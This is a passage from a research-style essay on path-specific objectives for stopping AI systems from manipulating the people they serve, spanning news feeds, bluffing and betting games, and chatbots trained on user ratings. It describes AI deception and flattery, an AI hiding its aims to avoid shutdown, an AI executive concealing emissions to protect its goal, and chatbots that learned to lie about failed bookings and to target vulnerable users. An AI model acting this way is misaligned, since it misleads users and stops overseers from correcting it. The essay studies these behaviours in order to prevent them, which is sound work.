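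They reply that a model that predicts behaviour well deserves some confidence. Poor predictions can also reveal a bad choice rule. In their tests, the further the assumed rule was from the true one, the worse the model predicted choices, and a platform can measure that error on real users. A platform could get firmer evidence about averages by showing the default feed to a random sample of users and measuring how many are agitated, much as trials of persuasive chatbots use control groups. This would give *q* for the population, but not the individual values needed when a recanting witness is present.

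The existing records also come from people whom recommenders have already changed. Carroll and colleagues' backward-working network addresses this by estimating users' initial preferences, and in the simulation it did so almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics. Predictions forward from those estimates were somewhat less accurate than the team's other predictions. The team suggests this is because errors in the estimated starting point carry over and because the random feed differs from the feeds in the records. The method also cannot go back further than a user's first recorded pick, and other platforms may already have shaped that user's tastes by then.

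Measuring the baseline again each month can make a temporary change permanent. Suppose the platform sets *q* to the share of readers who were agitated the month before. In ordinary months *q* is 0.2, the feed shows the calm article, and the share stays at 0.2. Then an election raises the share to 0.6 for one month. With *q* at 0.6, the outrage article scores higher the next month, and showing it agitates 70% of readers even though the election is over. The month after that, *q* is 0.7 and the feed shows the outrage article again. If the platform had simulated the baseline from the calm article instead, *q* would have returned to 0.2.

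### Inaction, and change for the worse

A feed cannot do nothing, since even an empty page affects the person who opens it. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face the same difficulty. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, they most often compare an algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, but some use another recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all as the baseline. In its own example about clickbait, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction and acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

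In other settings, inaction is possible but harmful. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and under a baseline of doing nothing they would not be taught or treated. The paper accepts that an inaction policy is hard to define in practice but defends it as a theoretical tool. It recommends more caution about influence where the policy is especially hard to define.

It also proposes an objective that permits some influence. A policy qualifies only if the person would judge it at least as good as inaction from every cognitive state they could reach. Among these policies, the designers choose one that they cannot improve from the viewpoint of one state without making it worse from that of another. A tutor would qualify if its pupils approved of the lessons both before and after taking them. But if the person would disapprove from even one state, the policy is ruled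 out, so often only inaction qualifies, as it does for Bob. Another of the eight objectives maximises people's reactions as they happen but forbids any departure from the natural evolution. In most of the paper's examples, that too leaves inaction as the only option.

The natural course may itself be bad for the person. The paper shows this by telling a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's example. A tired person does not want an AI trainer to nudge them into exercise, but once energised they are glad of the nudges. If the trainer is judged by the preferences the person would have had without its nudges, it should do nothing, just as the recommender should leave Bob alone. Most people would want to protect Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories and few would want to protect the tiredness, but the formal model does not distinguish the two.

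Designers could instead judge actions by what the person would want if they were calm and fully informed, but somebody then has to decide what that is. Even if they decide correctly, a system that pursues one fixed set of preferences may lead the person away from those preferences, as Derek's assistant does.

### Mixed measurements and long horizons

The state that designers want to protect is also hard to measure. Methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour also pick up moods, mistaken beliefs and lapses. Designers using such a method may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who gives in to a doughnut prefers it to the diet they asked for help with. Carroll and colleagues likewise use "preferences" in the 2022 work to mean whatever explains a person's behaviour at the moment, and they acknowledge that this does not capture long-term preferences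 well. In a news feed, an apparent change in political taste may reflect only a few days of anger.

Modelling beliefs separately would help, but the designers would also have to ensure that the system could not gain by deceiving people. They could, for example, score each action as the person would judge it with correct beliefs, which would require them to decide which beliefs are correct.

The time horizon matters both for the system's training and for the baseline. Some researchers recommend short training horizons as a way to avoid influence. The 2024 paper finds that shortening the horizon can have three effects:

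- The system cannot learn forms of influence that take more steps than the horizon allows.
- Influence that costs something at first may not have time to pay off, as when Bob sees only two conspiracy theories.
- The system no longer takes account of influence that does damage later. Clickbait gains clicks today and loses readers' trust tomorrow, so a system trained only on the next click will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

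The second problem returns when the horizon is long. The paper proves this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the person's average long-run reward is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that adds up their reactions has an incentive to cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

For a path-specific objective, designers also have to decide how much of the system's behaviour the default replaces. Farquhar and colleagues' formal definition replaces only the present action, after which the agent's expected policy continues. If a feed shows one outraged article a day, this means comparing a month of thirty outraged articles with a month of one calm article and twenty-nine outraged ones. The "natural" reader ends that month almost as agitated as the real one. The policy baseline avoids this problem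 by replacing the later actions too, but it requires predicting a month of a person's life under a feed they never saw.

### Harm, and effects without a reference

The same choice arises in counterfactual accounts of harm, which Carey and colleagues list among the ethical ideas that causal models can help express. On these accounts, an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some default. Out of every ten readers, the outraged article agitates five more than the calm article would and two fewer than the eyewitness report would. Whether showing it leaves readers worse or better off depends on which of the other two the feed would otherwise have shown.

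*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (Peña, 2023) proposes measures that avoid the problem because they need no default. It starts from Pearl's hiring example, in which a policy maker wants to know what mix of men and women employers would hire if they could not ask about an applicant's sex. Pearl's natural indirect effect gives men and women their own qualifications but has the employer treat everyone as a woman, or everyone as a man. The answer can depend on which the analyst picks, and neither matches a policy under which the employer doesn't know the applicant's sex.

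Peña therefore averages over the whole population. The new direct effect compares the two actions at each value of the mediator and weights each comparison by how common that value is among everybody, treated or not. The new indirect effect averages the mediator's influence across the actions that people actually received.

The difference shows in Pearl's example of a drug that helps patients both directly and by raising the level of an enzyme. The drug increases the chance of recovery by 46 percentage points, and its natural direct effect is 32 points, so Pearl concludes that a cheaper version with no effect on the enzyme would lose about 30% of the benefit. Peña's direct effect is between 32 and 43 points, depending on how many people take the drug, so the loss is between 7% and 30%, and it equals Pearl's figure only if nobody takes the drug. Peña would keep the older measures for questions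 with an obvious reference, such as whether an employer would still hire a particular woman if she had a man's qualifications.

In the news feed, this measure does not solve the designers' problem, because it replaces the reference with the current mix of articles, which the recommender controls. If a share *p* of readers currently sees the outraged article, then 0.2 + 0.5*p* of all readers are agitated, and Peña's direct effect of outrage is −0.06 + 0.10*p*. At *p* = 0, this equals the natural direct effect of −0.06. Once more than 60% of readers see the outraged article, the effect is positive, and a feed trained on this measure would choose that article.

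## Signalling games and human feedback: protecting what another party believes

Beliefs can be true or false, unlike the moods and tastes that the recommender cases were meant to protect, so designers may want a system that informs people without deceiving them. But the path-specific objective removes the incentive to change a protected belief, whether the change would make the belief more or less accurate.

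### A bluff that stops paying

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested the objective on two small games. In each, one player sends a signal, and another sees it and then makes a decision.

In the bluffing game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Only the defender knows which. The defender either holds its ground or retreats, and the attacker then decides whether to attack. The attacker earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The defender earns 2 if it is not attacked, and also earns 1 for holding its ground if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

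The game has an equilibrium in which every defender holds its ground and the attacker attacks only those who retreat. Neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. A weak defender earns 2 by bluffing, but would be attacked and earn only 1 if it honestly retreated. The attacker cannot gain by attacking defenders who hold, because nine in ten of them are strong.

Path-specific training cuts the arrow from the defender's move to the attacker's decision and fills in a decision that the move cannot change. For a weak defender, the payoffs are then:

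| Move | Real payoff | Score with "no attack" filled in | Score with "attack" filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold (bluff) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Retreat (honest) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Retreat scores 1 more whichever default decision the designers fill in, because the payoff is the sum of its two parts. In the news feed example, the default mattered because article and mood interacted.

The weak defender scores 3 but actually earns 1, because the attacker sees it retreat and attacks. Honesty lowers the defender's average payoff across both types from 2.9 to 2.8 and raises the attacker's from 0.9 to 1.

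The method works in this game because a weak defender that bluffs by holding its ground loses 1 point however the attacker reacts. Once the attacker's reaction no longer counts, that loss is the only difference between bluffing and retreating, and without it the two would tie. In conversation, a false statement is usually no harder to make than a true one, so ties are much more likely.

### What counts as deception

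To judge their agents, Sahbane and colleagues use a causal definition that Ward had developed with Everitt and others. One player deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other player's decision.
2. The other player believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The deceiver does not believe it.

Intention means roughly what it meant for the robot, which is that the deceiver would be content with a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The definition of belief also refers only to behaviour. A player believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the statement was false.

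A weak defender's bluff meets all three conditions. The attacker stays away, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender does not believe this. A weak defender would prefer to retreat if the attacker were certain to stay away, so it holds its ground to prevent the attack. The third condition requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, so the definition also covers a system that makes a false claim without any view on whether it is true.

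Requiring intention excludes people whom a system leaves uninformed as a side effect. An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), uses a broader definition that mentions neither beliefs nor intentions. Roughly, an AI has an incentive to deceive someone about a fact if its best policy influences what that person does, this influence would disappear if the person could see the fact, and the person would then act differently.

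Their example is an AI that predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. It earns a reward of 1 for a precise prediction in coordinates that no human can interpret, and nothing for a plain "yes" or "no". It gives the coordinates, so its human operator can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The AI has an incentive to deceive the operator under the 2022 definition, but it deceives nobody under the later one, because it gains nothing from the operator's ignorance. The path-specific objective would not change its behaviour, because no path runs from the operator's guess to its reward, so designers who want the operator informed have to reward readable predictions.

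Ward and colleagues also describe a game in which an AI conceals its aims to avoid being shut down. The AI is equally likely to share human aims or to oppose them. It gains 1 point for acting on its own aims and loses 1 for acting against them. It also gains 10 points if the human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An AI that opposes human aims but pretends to help scores −1 + 10 = 9. If it acted openly, the human would shut it down and it would score 1 − 10 = −9.

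If the human's decision is held at "leave it running", pretending would still score 9, but open hostility would score 11. A path-specific AI would therefore reveal its aims, and the human would shut it down. This is an improvement only if the human can act before the AI does serious damage.

### Losing an honest adviser

In the second game that Sahbane and colleagues tested, a signaller sees a number, equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to a bettor, who tries to guess the one the signaller saw. The signaller gains when the bettor is right, but in one round in ten it can gain more if the bettor picks the next number instead, with 0 following 2. The signaller can report the true number in every round, or lie when it can gain more by doing so. Either way, the bettor should follow the signal, because it is right at least nine times in ten.

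Suppose a correct bet is worth 1 to the signaller and a successful trick is worth 2. The averages are:

| Signaller | Signaller's payoff | Bets the bettor gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 100% |
| Lies when it pays | 1.1 | 90% |
| Sends random numbers | 0.4 | 33% |

The signaller's payoff depends only on the bet. When the designers hold the bet fixed, every signal earns the same payoff, so the path-specific agent learns nothing. Its signals are no better than random numbers, and the bettor would be much better off with the liar. A different default bet doesn't help, because it would also be the same for every signal.

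Sahbane and colleagues conclude that a path-specific agent will not persuade, teach or coordinate with people, which slightly overstates the case. In the bluffing game, the path-specific defender's move still shows the attacker whether it is weak, because a weak defender has its own reason to retreat. The method removes only the information that an agent would have given for the sake of its effect on the recipient. However, that is most of the information people want from a tutor or a medical adviser.

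A third game from Ward and colleagues has the same difficulty with higher stakes. An AI in a nuclear command system can reveal or withhold an intelligence report without knowing its contents. Its reward depends only on preventing a launch, whereas the human commander wants to launch if and only if an attack is coming. If the commander thinks an attack is unlikely, the AI withholds the report, since nothing in it could make a launch less likely. If the commander thinks an attack is likely, the AI reveals the report because it might contain reassuring news. Holding the commander's decision fixed would remove the AI's reason to reveal the report as well as its reason to withhold it.

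### Checking policies for deception

Sahbane and colleagues compared the path-specific objective with shielding, which leaves the causal path in place and rejects policies that use it to deceive. Training starts from a reference policy known to be honest. When the agent finds a policy that gets more reward, the shield tests the three conditions in every possible combination of circumstances. If the policy deceives in any of them, the shield rejects it. Otherwise the policy becomes the new reference.

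| Training method | Bluffing game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceives | Deceives |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Shielding therefore keeps the honest adviser, but it requires much more checking. The betting game has only six combinations of circumstances, from three numbers in each of two kinds of round, whereas twenty yes-or-no variables would give more than a million. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a sample instead, but a sample could miss lies that an agent rarely tells. In both games, deception benefits the deceiver because it is rare enough for the other player to keep trusting the signal.

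The designers also need an honest policy to start from, and nobody knows whether searching from it will lead to a good one. The experiments covered only single decisions, with the other player's policy fixed. In a real conversation, the designers would need a model of what the other person believes and how that person would have acted on different evidence.

A shield that checks for false beliefs also misses manipulation through true ones. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a game in which a manipulator steers players through truthful disclosures, each of which rules out some of the ways play could continue, so nobody need end up with a false belief. In the paper's basic model, the manipulator can bring about any possible course of play at a cost that grows only in proportion to the length of the game, even though the number of possible courses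 grows exponentially.

### Scoring beliefs against the facts

Another way to leave the path open is to grade the beliefs it produces. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this for conversations between language models, such as one where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured "belief misalignment", how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts after each of the speaker's turns.

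An earlier measure recorded only how much the listener's beliefs changed. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a house has a garage. The seller says it has one, and the buyer becomes 95% sure. The belief has moved by 0.45 whether or not the garage exists, so this measure cannot distinguish teaching from deception. Measuring the belief's distance from the truth separates the two cases, because that distance is 0.05 if there is a garage and 0.95 if there is not.

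Abdulhai and colleagues found that their measure of deception, belief misalignment, agreed with human judgements better than four existing measures. The eight models they tested in 2025 deceived in about 26% of turns when given seemingly harmless instructions. Models trained on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%. Further training against belief misalignment reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The listeners were trusting language models, so these rates may not apply to people.

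This approach rewards the system for what the listener believes, which is what Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid for delicate states. That is reasonable when the belief is about whether a house has a garage, because somebody knows the answer, but it would be much harder to justify for a voter's opinion about immigration.

### When beliefs determine the reward

People who rate an AI system's answers are in much the same position as the bettor, except that their ratings also determine what the system learns. Armstrong and colleagues point out that once a system maximises its reward function while still learning it, human feedback becomes one of the things it tries to influence. Everitt and colleagues analysed remedies for reward tampering that stop a system from gaining by rewriting its reward function, but these remedies rely on the assumption that people have a fixed task in mind.

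A system can influence people's beliefs, and what they want it to do often depends on those beliefs. Belief tampering occurs when a system changes its trainers' beliefs in ways its designers did not intend. It can remain worthwhile for the system even when reward tampering does not.

Suppose an AI chief executive runs a company for its shareholders. It first decides whether to publish the company's emissions figures and then chooses between two plants. The old plant earns 10 and causes environmental damage worth 8, while the cleaner one earns 6 and causes none. At first, the shareholders want only profit. If they see the figures, they will want profit minus damage and will update the AI's reward function to match.

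| What the designers use to score the AI | Publish | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever reward function is in force at the time | 6 | 10 |
| The present reward function, allowing for how updates would change the AI's later choices | 6 | 10 |
| The present reward function, planning as if it will never change | 10 | 10 |
| Whatever the shareholders want at the time, learnt from their feedback | 6 | 10 |
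| What the shareholders would have wanted had the AI published | 6 | 6 |

The second design conceals the figures to protect its present goal, just as the rock-gathering agent avoided the user who would have corrected it. The fourth design is safe from reward tampering when people's wishes are fixed, since it uses feedback only as evidence about those wishes. When wishes can change, it gains by keeping them easy to satisfy, which it might do by hiding the figures or persuading the shareholders that global warming isn't real.

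The third design has no incentive to conceal anything. If it publishes, it runs the cleaner plant after the shareholders correct it, though its behaviour may change abruptly then.

The agent in the last design has a counterfactual reward function, with publication as the default. It runs the cleaner plant even if it conceals the figures. If the default were not to publish, it would run the old plant and score 10 either way. The designers therefore need a default that draws out people's wishes without distorting them. If they already know which questions would do that, they can ask those questions themselves and avoid much of the risky interaction.

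The two ties also depend on beliefs having no other effect on the company. Suppose some shareholders sell when they see the figures, which raises the company's borrowing costs by 1. Publishing then scores 9 against 10 for concealing in the third design, and 5 against 6 in the last, so both designs favour concealing. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Engineers may be able to ensure this when the reward function is a piece of code, but shareholders act on what they believe.

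### False information and changed wishes

The example leaves open whether publication changes the shareholders' wishes or only their information. Perhaps they always cared about environmental damage but didn't know that the company was causing any. In that case, the right reward from the start is profit minus damage. An AI scored on the actual damage gets 6 from the cleaner plant and 2 from the old one whether or not it publishes, so it gains nothing from concealment.

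Everitt and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem, in which the agent tampers with the input to its reward function. In one version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera. Its reward depends on how many diamonds the camera shows in the goal area, so it covers its view with fake diamonds and goes to that area.

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are. The agent needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will see later, so it has reason to keep track of the real diamonds. In the company example, the score would use the AI's own estimate of emissions rather than the figures it gives the shareholders. This works only if the reward function can interpret that estimate correctly. Otherwise, the AI may be able to raise its score by entering states that the reward function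 misinterprets.

Terms for human feedback are divided in a similar way. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "feedback tampering" for any case where an agent manipulates a human into giving more positive feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values, and calls exploiting flaws in people's feedback "feedback gaming". It also notes that the same behaviour can sometimes fit either description mathematically. For example, if the AI persuades the shareholders that pollution is harmless, a modeller could treat this as a false belief about damage or as a change in what the shareholders want from the company.

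### Dividing a person's beliefs

Designers could try to protect only some of people's beliefs, to prevent manipulation while still letting the AI advise them honestly. The shareholders' beliefs about the emissions figures could go into the robust state, which the AI may influence, and their views on how to run the company could go into the delicate state. The recommender simulation similarly separated loyalty from interests.

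Beliefs are harder to separate because people infer some of them from others. A shareholder who already thinks emissions are harmful and learns how much the company emits will probably conclude that it should emit less. To score publication, the designers would need to know how shareholders would act if they had learnt the figures but not drawn this conclusion, and few such shareholders may exist. As with the players who had learnt to use the mace, a model could then use the unprotected belief as a stand-in for the protected one.

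If the designers protect the whole chain of beliefs, the AI gains nothing by informing anyone, as in the betting game. If they protect only the conclusion, the AI is rewarded for giving information to people who are assumed not to reason from it. Ratings raise the same problem, because someone who reads a summary has to learn from it before judging whether it is useful, and what they learn also affects how much they trust its author.

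Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe and that deciding which parts of the world are delicate is a complicated ethical choice. These problems compound each other here, because designers have to decide which of a person's inferences the system may prompt and then measure beliefs the person may never have expressed.

Another possibility is to distinguish between the routes by which information reaches a person. In the discussion below *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, a reader doubted that anyone could define "covert" influence objectively, since almost anything appeals to somebody's biases. The reader proposed defining manipulation as influence that breaks through a person's boundary, like something that pierces a bacterium's membrane instead of passing through the channels the bacterium controls. A reply accepted that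 manipulation may bypass rational deliberation but pointed out that such a membrane is hard to define for a mind, which receives honest and manipulative arguments alike through the eyes and ears.

### Feedback for a newly trained agent

Designers could instead change which agent learns from people's feedback, without dividing people's beliefs into protected and unprotected parts. Once an agent has influenced someone, that person's ratings would train only a new agent, from scratch, so the first agent would never receive the resulting reward. Anthropic did something similar, for other reasons, in its early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, training a new model in each round of feedback.

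This removes the gain from gradually winning over the people who will rate the same agent later, but not the gain from misleading them within a single answer. Suppose raters give 9 out of 10 to a confident but wrong answer and 6 to a hesitant but correct one. A new agent trained on those ratings learns that confidence scores higher, even though another agent wrote the answers. The data still reflects the path through the rater's beliefs, as it did for the click predictor that learned from users whom the feed had already influenced. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* likewise notes that the incentive to influence people exists even in one-step interactions.

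Waiting for a new agent also makes feedback less frequent. In some training methods, the person and the system work on a task together, and the system asks questions and adjusts as it goes. These methods would lose that exchange if all learning were postponed until the next agent.

*Alignment of Language Agents* suggests a related separation, in which one person talks to the system and another evaluates its behaviour. Because the evaluator has not gone through the whole relationship, they may recognise flattery that worked on the user. But an evaluator who reads the conversation also reads the system's arguments, so the system can still gain by persuading them. The system may also have a motive for persuasion that is unrelated to ratings. The same paper warns that a language agent might talk a human gatekeeper into giving it access to the internet or physical equipment.

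A second model could protect evaluators from the arguments by first summarising how each one is meant to change its reader's beliefs. The evaluator would refuse to read an argument if the intended change seemed undesirable. This relies on the summary being less persuasive than the argument, just as reading that a friend has adopted extreme views is less likely to convert someone than reading what the friend read. The extra step would roughly double the evaluator's work, and the summariser would also need training from people whose beliefs it could influence.

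## Chatbots that change beliefs and mood

Companies train chatbots on ratings from paid evaluators and on reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. A user's reaction depends partly on how the reply affected their knowledge, opinions and mood, so a chatbot can get better reactions by changing any of these.

### From the reply to the rating

In a causal graph of this arrangement, the reply is the decision and the rating is the utility. The reply affects the user's knowledge (the facts they take from it), opinions (what they conclude) and mood, and all of these affect the rating. The reply also affects the rating directly, because people reward things like a clear layout. Knowledge affects opinions and mood, since people draw conclusions from what they learn and may be pleased or upset by it. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's knowledge,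 opinions and mood.

Suppose the designers protect only mood. They choose a default reply, such as a plain answer without praise or blame, and score every other reply by

rating(reply, mood(default reply))

This is the rating the user would give the reply if their mood were what it would have been after the plain answer.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a café plan that leaves out the rent is sound. A frank reply points out the omission, a flattering reply praises the plan, and the default reply just summarises it. The user gives any reply 4 points out of 10, then adds 2 if they learn something useful, 3 if they end up convinced that the plan is sound, and 3 if they end up pleased. The frank reply gets 6 and the flattering one gets 10.

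If the designers hold the user's mood at what it would have been after the summary, the flattering reply's score falls to 7. It still scores higher than the frank reply because the user believes the praise. Protecting mood alone is not enough in this example, so the designers also have to decide how to treat the user's opinions.

### What models learn from users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained Llama chatbots partly to get "Love" reactions, shown as hearts, from users. The researchers first trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction. They then trained three chatbots using this prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety, changing only how much weight the prediction had. They tested each chatbot on at least a million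 prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were still rare after the 28% increase, which took them from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The trained chatbots also sounded more cheerful.

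This shows that training on hearts changes how a chatbot treats people in emotional conversations, but not that the extra hearts came from changes in mood. Han and colleagues did not measure mood, and users may simply like a cheerful style. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This, rather than a change in mood, is probably why the chatbot learned to say goodbye more and end conversations early. A path-specific rating that protected mood would not stop it from doing so.

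OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release began. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. But the update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

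Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reactions. A user test like this measures a new model's total effect on ratings, so it counts approval earned through flattery as a success.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, with conversations of one or two turns. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

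These settings also show which kinds of influence a path-specific rating could address. The experiments did not include such a rating, so the last column of the table is an inference from how the simulated users behaved.

| Setting | What the model learned | Would a path-specific rating remove the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for drug use, violence or theft | To encourage it | Mostly not, because the user wanted this before the reply |
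| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | The gain from lying, if the designers protect the user's belief about the booking and the default reply reports the failure |
| A user is unsure about a risky choice | To leave out the harms | Yes, if the designers protect the user's choice |
| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view | Mostly not, because the user already held the view |

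In the booking setting, the lie earns a thumbs-up because the user believes it. A user who knew the booking had failed would probably not reward a message claiming success. In the risky-choice setting, the simulated users who went ahead with the choice had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues call an unrealistic part of their set-up. Protecting the choice would remove that gain in ratings.

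In the other two settings, the chatbot panders to a wish or opinion that the user already has. The default reply would leave that wish or opinion in place, so pandering to it still scores well. Under a path-specific rating, the chatbot gains nothing by making people want approval for something harmful, but it still gains by giving approval to people who already want it.

Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harm almost only when talking to the vulnerable 2%. Paid evaluators are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

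Ordinary safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this screening stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings but led it to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

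All of these users were simulated, so the experiments do not show how many real people would reward such replies. But the 2% result suggests that even a small minority could be enough.

### What the designers would have to know

Designers who want to protect mood with a path-specific rating need three things:

1. A measure of users' moods after they read replies, from a short survey or from what they write next.
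2. An estimate of the mood each user would have been in after the default reply. Showing that reply to a random sample of users would give averages.
3. A model that predicts ratings from the reply and the user's mood as separate inputs, so that the designers can fill in the default mood.

Meta's experience suggests that predicting ratings is feasible. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the average score from its reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the model's only input was the conversation, so its predictions included whatever effect each reply had on mood. Designers would need mood data to separate that effect from the rest of the predicted rating.

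Even with such data, they would have to separate the effect of mood from other differences between users. Cheerful people may enjoy most replies and also rate generously. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which users' objectives affect both what they ask and which answer they prefer. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about chatbot replies, the type of prompt and the user's objective are perfectly correlated. The data therefore include no one with one objective who wrote the other kind of prompt, just as the matchmaking system had no data on players who had learnt to use the mace without overrating it.

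The weakest assumption is that what people learn from a reply has no effect on their mood. The café owner is disappointed because they now know about the rent. Their knowledge therefore affects the rating both directly, since the information is useful, and through their disappointment. If the designers protect mood completely, the score becomes

rating(reply, knowledge(reply), mood(default reply, knowledge(default reply)))

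The calculation uses both what the user learned from the actual reply and what the same user would have learned from the default reply, so the user's knowledge is a recanting witness. In the general model used by Farquhar and colleagues, this problem arises only over several steps, but in a chat it can arise within a single exchange, because a person can learn something, be upset by it and rate the reply.

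Designers could instead remove only the reply's direct effect on mood and let mood respond to what the user actually learns:

rating(reply, knowledge(reply), mood(default reply, knowledge(reply)))

This resembles the version that Nabi and colleagues used for HIV treatment. Knowledge now has a single value, so data can determine the score under the usual assumptions about unmeasured causes and cross-world independence. The data must also include people who saw only the default reply but already knew what the other reply would have taught them. With this version, however, the chatbot can gain by telling people cheerful facts and leaving out unwelcome ones, as Williams and colleagues' model learned to do when users were considering something risky.

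### Related methods

It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model on a path-specific rating. Ward and colleagues left it to future work to test how far path-specific objectives reduce manipulation in practice. Williams and colleagues were unsure whether any existing proposal, including path-specific objectives, would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use similar ideas but protect something other than the user's state.

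*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) aims to stop a model's answers from depending on irrelevant facts about the user. Such facts can affect training because reward models may score the same answer differently when the prompt includes demographic information. The paper also cites evidence that preference models favour answers that match a user's stated views. If a similar method covered stated views, it could reduce flattery of the user's existing opinions, which a path-specific rating does not remove. It would not need to predict anyone's mood, because it compares answers to different versions of a prompt. But it would not address replies that change the user and then benefit from the change.

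*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies a similar idea to features of the reply, such as its length. Ideally, one would compare each reply with a version that differed only in length, but turning a 100-word reply into an equivalent 50-word one is very hard. The method instead requires part of the reward model's internal representation to be statistically independent of length. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for the reward to ignore length.

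A third method protects the model's answers from pressure by the user. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, want a language model to change its answer when a user offers good evidence but not when the user merely insists. They compare the model's answer with a reference, which is the answer it would have given in a context without the pressure. This can be done without further training. The reference plays the same role as the default in a path-specific objective, but it is much easier to obtain because researchers can run the same model again in a different context, which they can't do with a person.

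### Compared with what?

The choice of default did not affect the ranking in the café example, because the points for mood simply added to the rest, but it reversed the ranking in the news feed. Trials of chatbots likewise give different answers depending on the comparison. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the choice can change the direction of a measured effect as well as its size. These are some of the randomised experiments that the essay discusses:

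| What people did | What the comparison group did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used Therabot, a therapy chatbot, for four weeks (2025) | Waited for access to it | Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more with the chatbot |
| Talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes | Watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts | Loneliness fell only with the chatbot |
| Talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes | Talked to an anonymous stranger online | Loneliness fell by about the same amount in both groups |
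| Explored facts about crime or vaccines with ChatGPT | Did no exploring | Beliefs were more accurate with the chatbot |
| Explored facts about crime or vaccines with ChatGPT | Searched the web | No detectable difference in accuracy |
| Discussed a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot | Discussed it with a chatbot that did not flatter | The flattered group felt more in the right and less inclined to apologise |

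The Therabot result may exaggerate the chatbot's benefit, because being on a waiting list can make symptoms worse. The loneliness experiments had no group that spent the time with friends or family, and Tappin also criticises their design and analysis. Several of these studies used older models, so the effect sizes may not apply to current chatbots.

In the experiments on personal conflicts, published in *Science*, one version of the non-flattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Tappin points out that a person would more likely have talked to a spouse or friend, who might have flattered them just as much. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether chatbots make society worse off.

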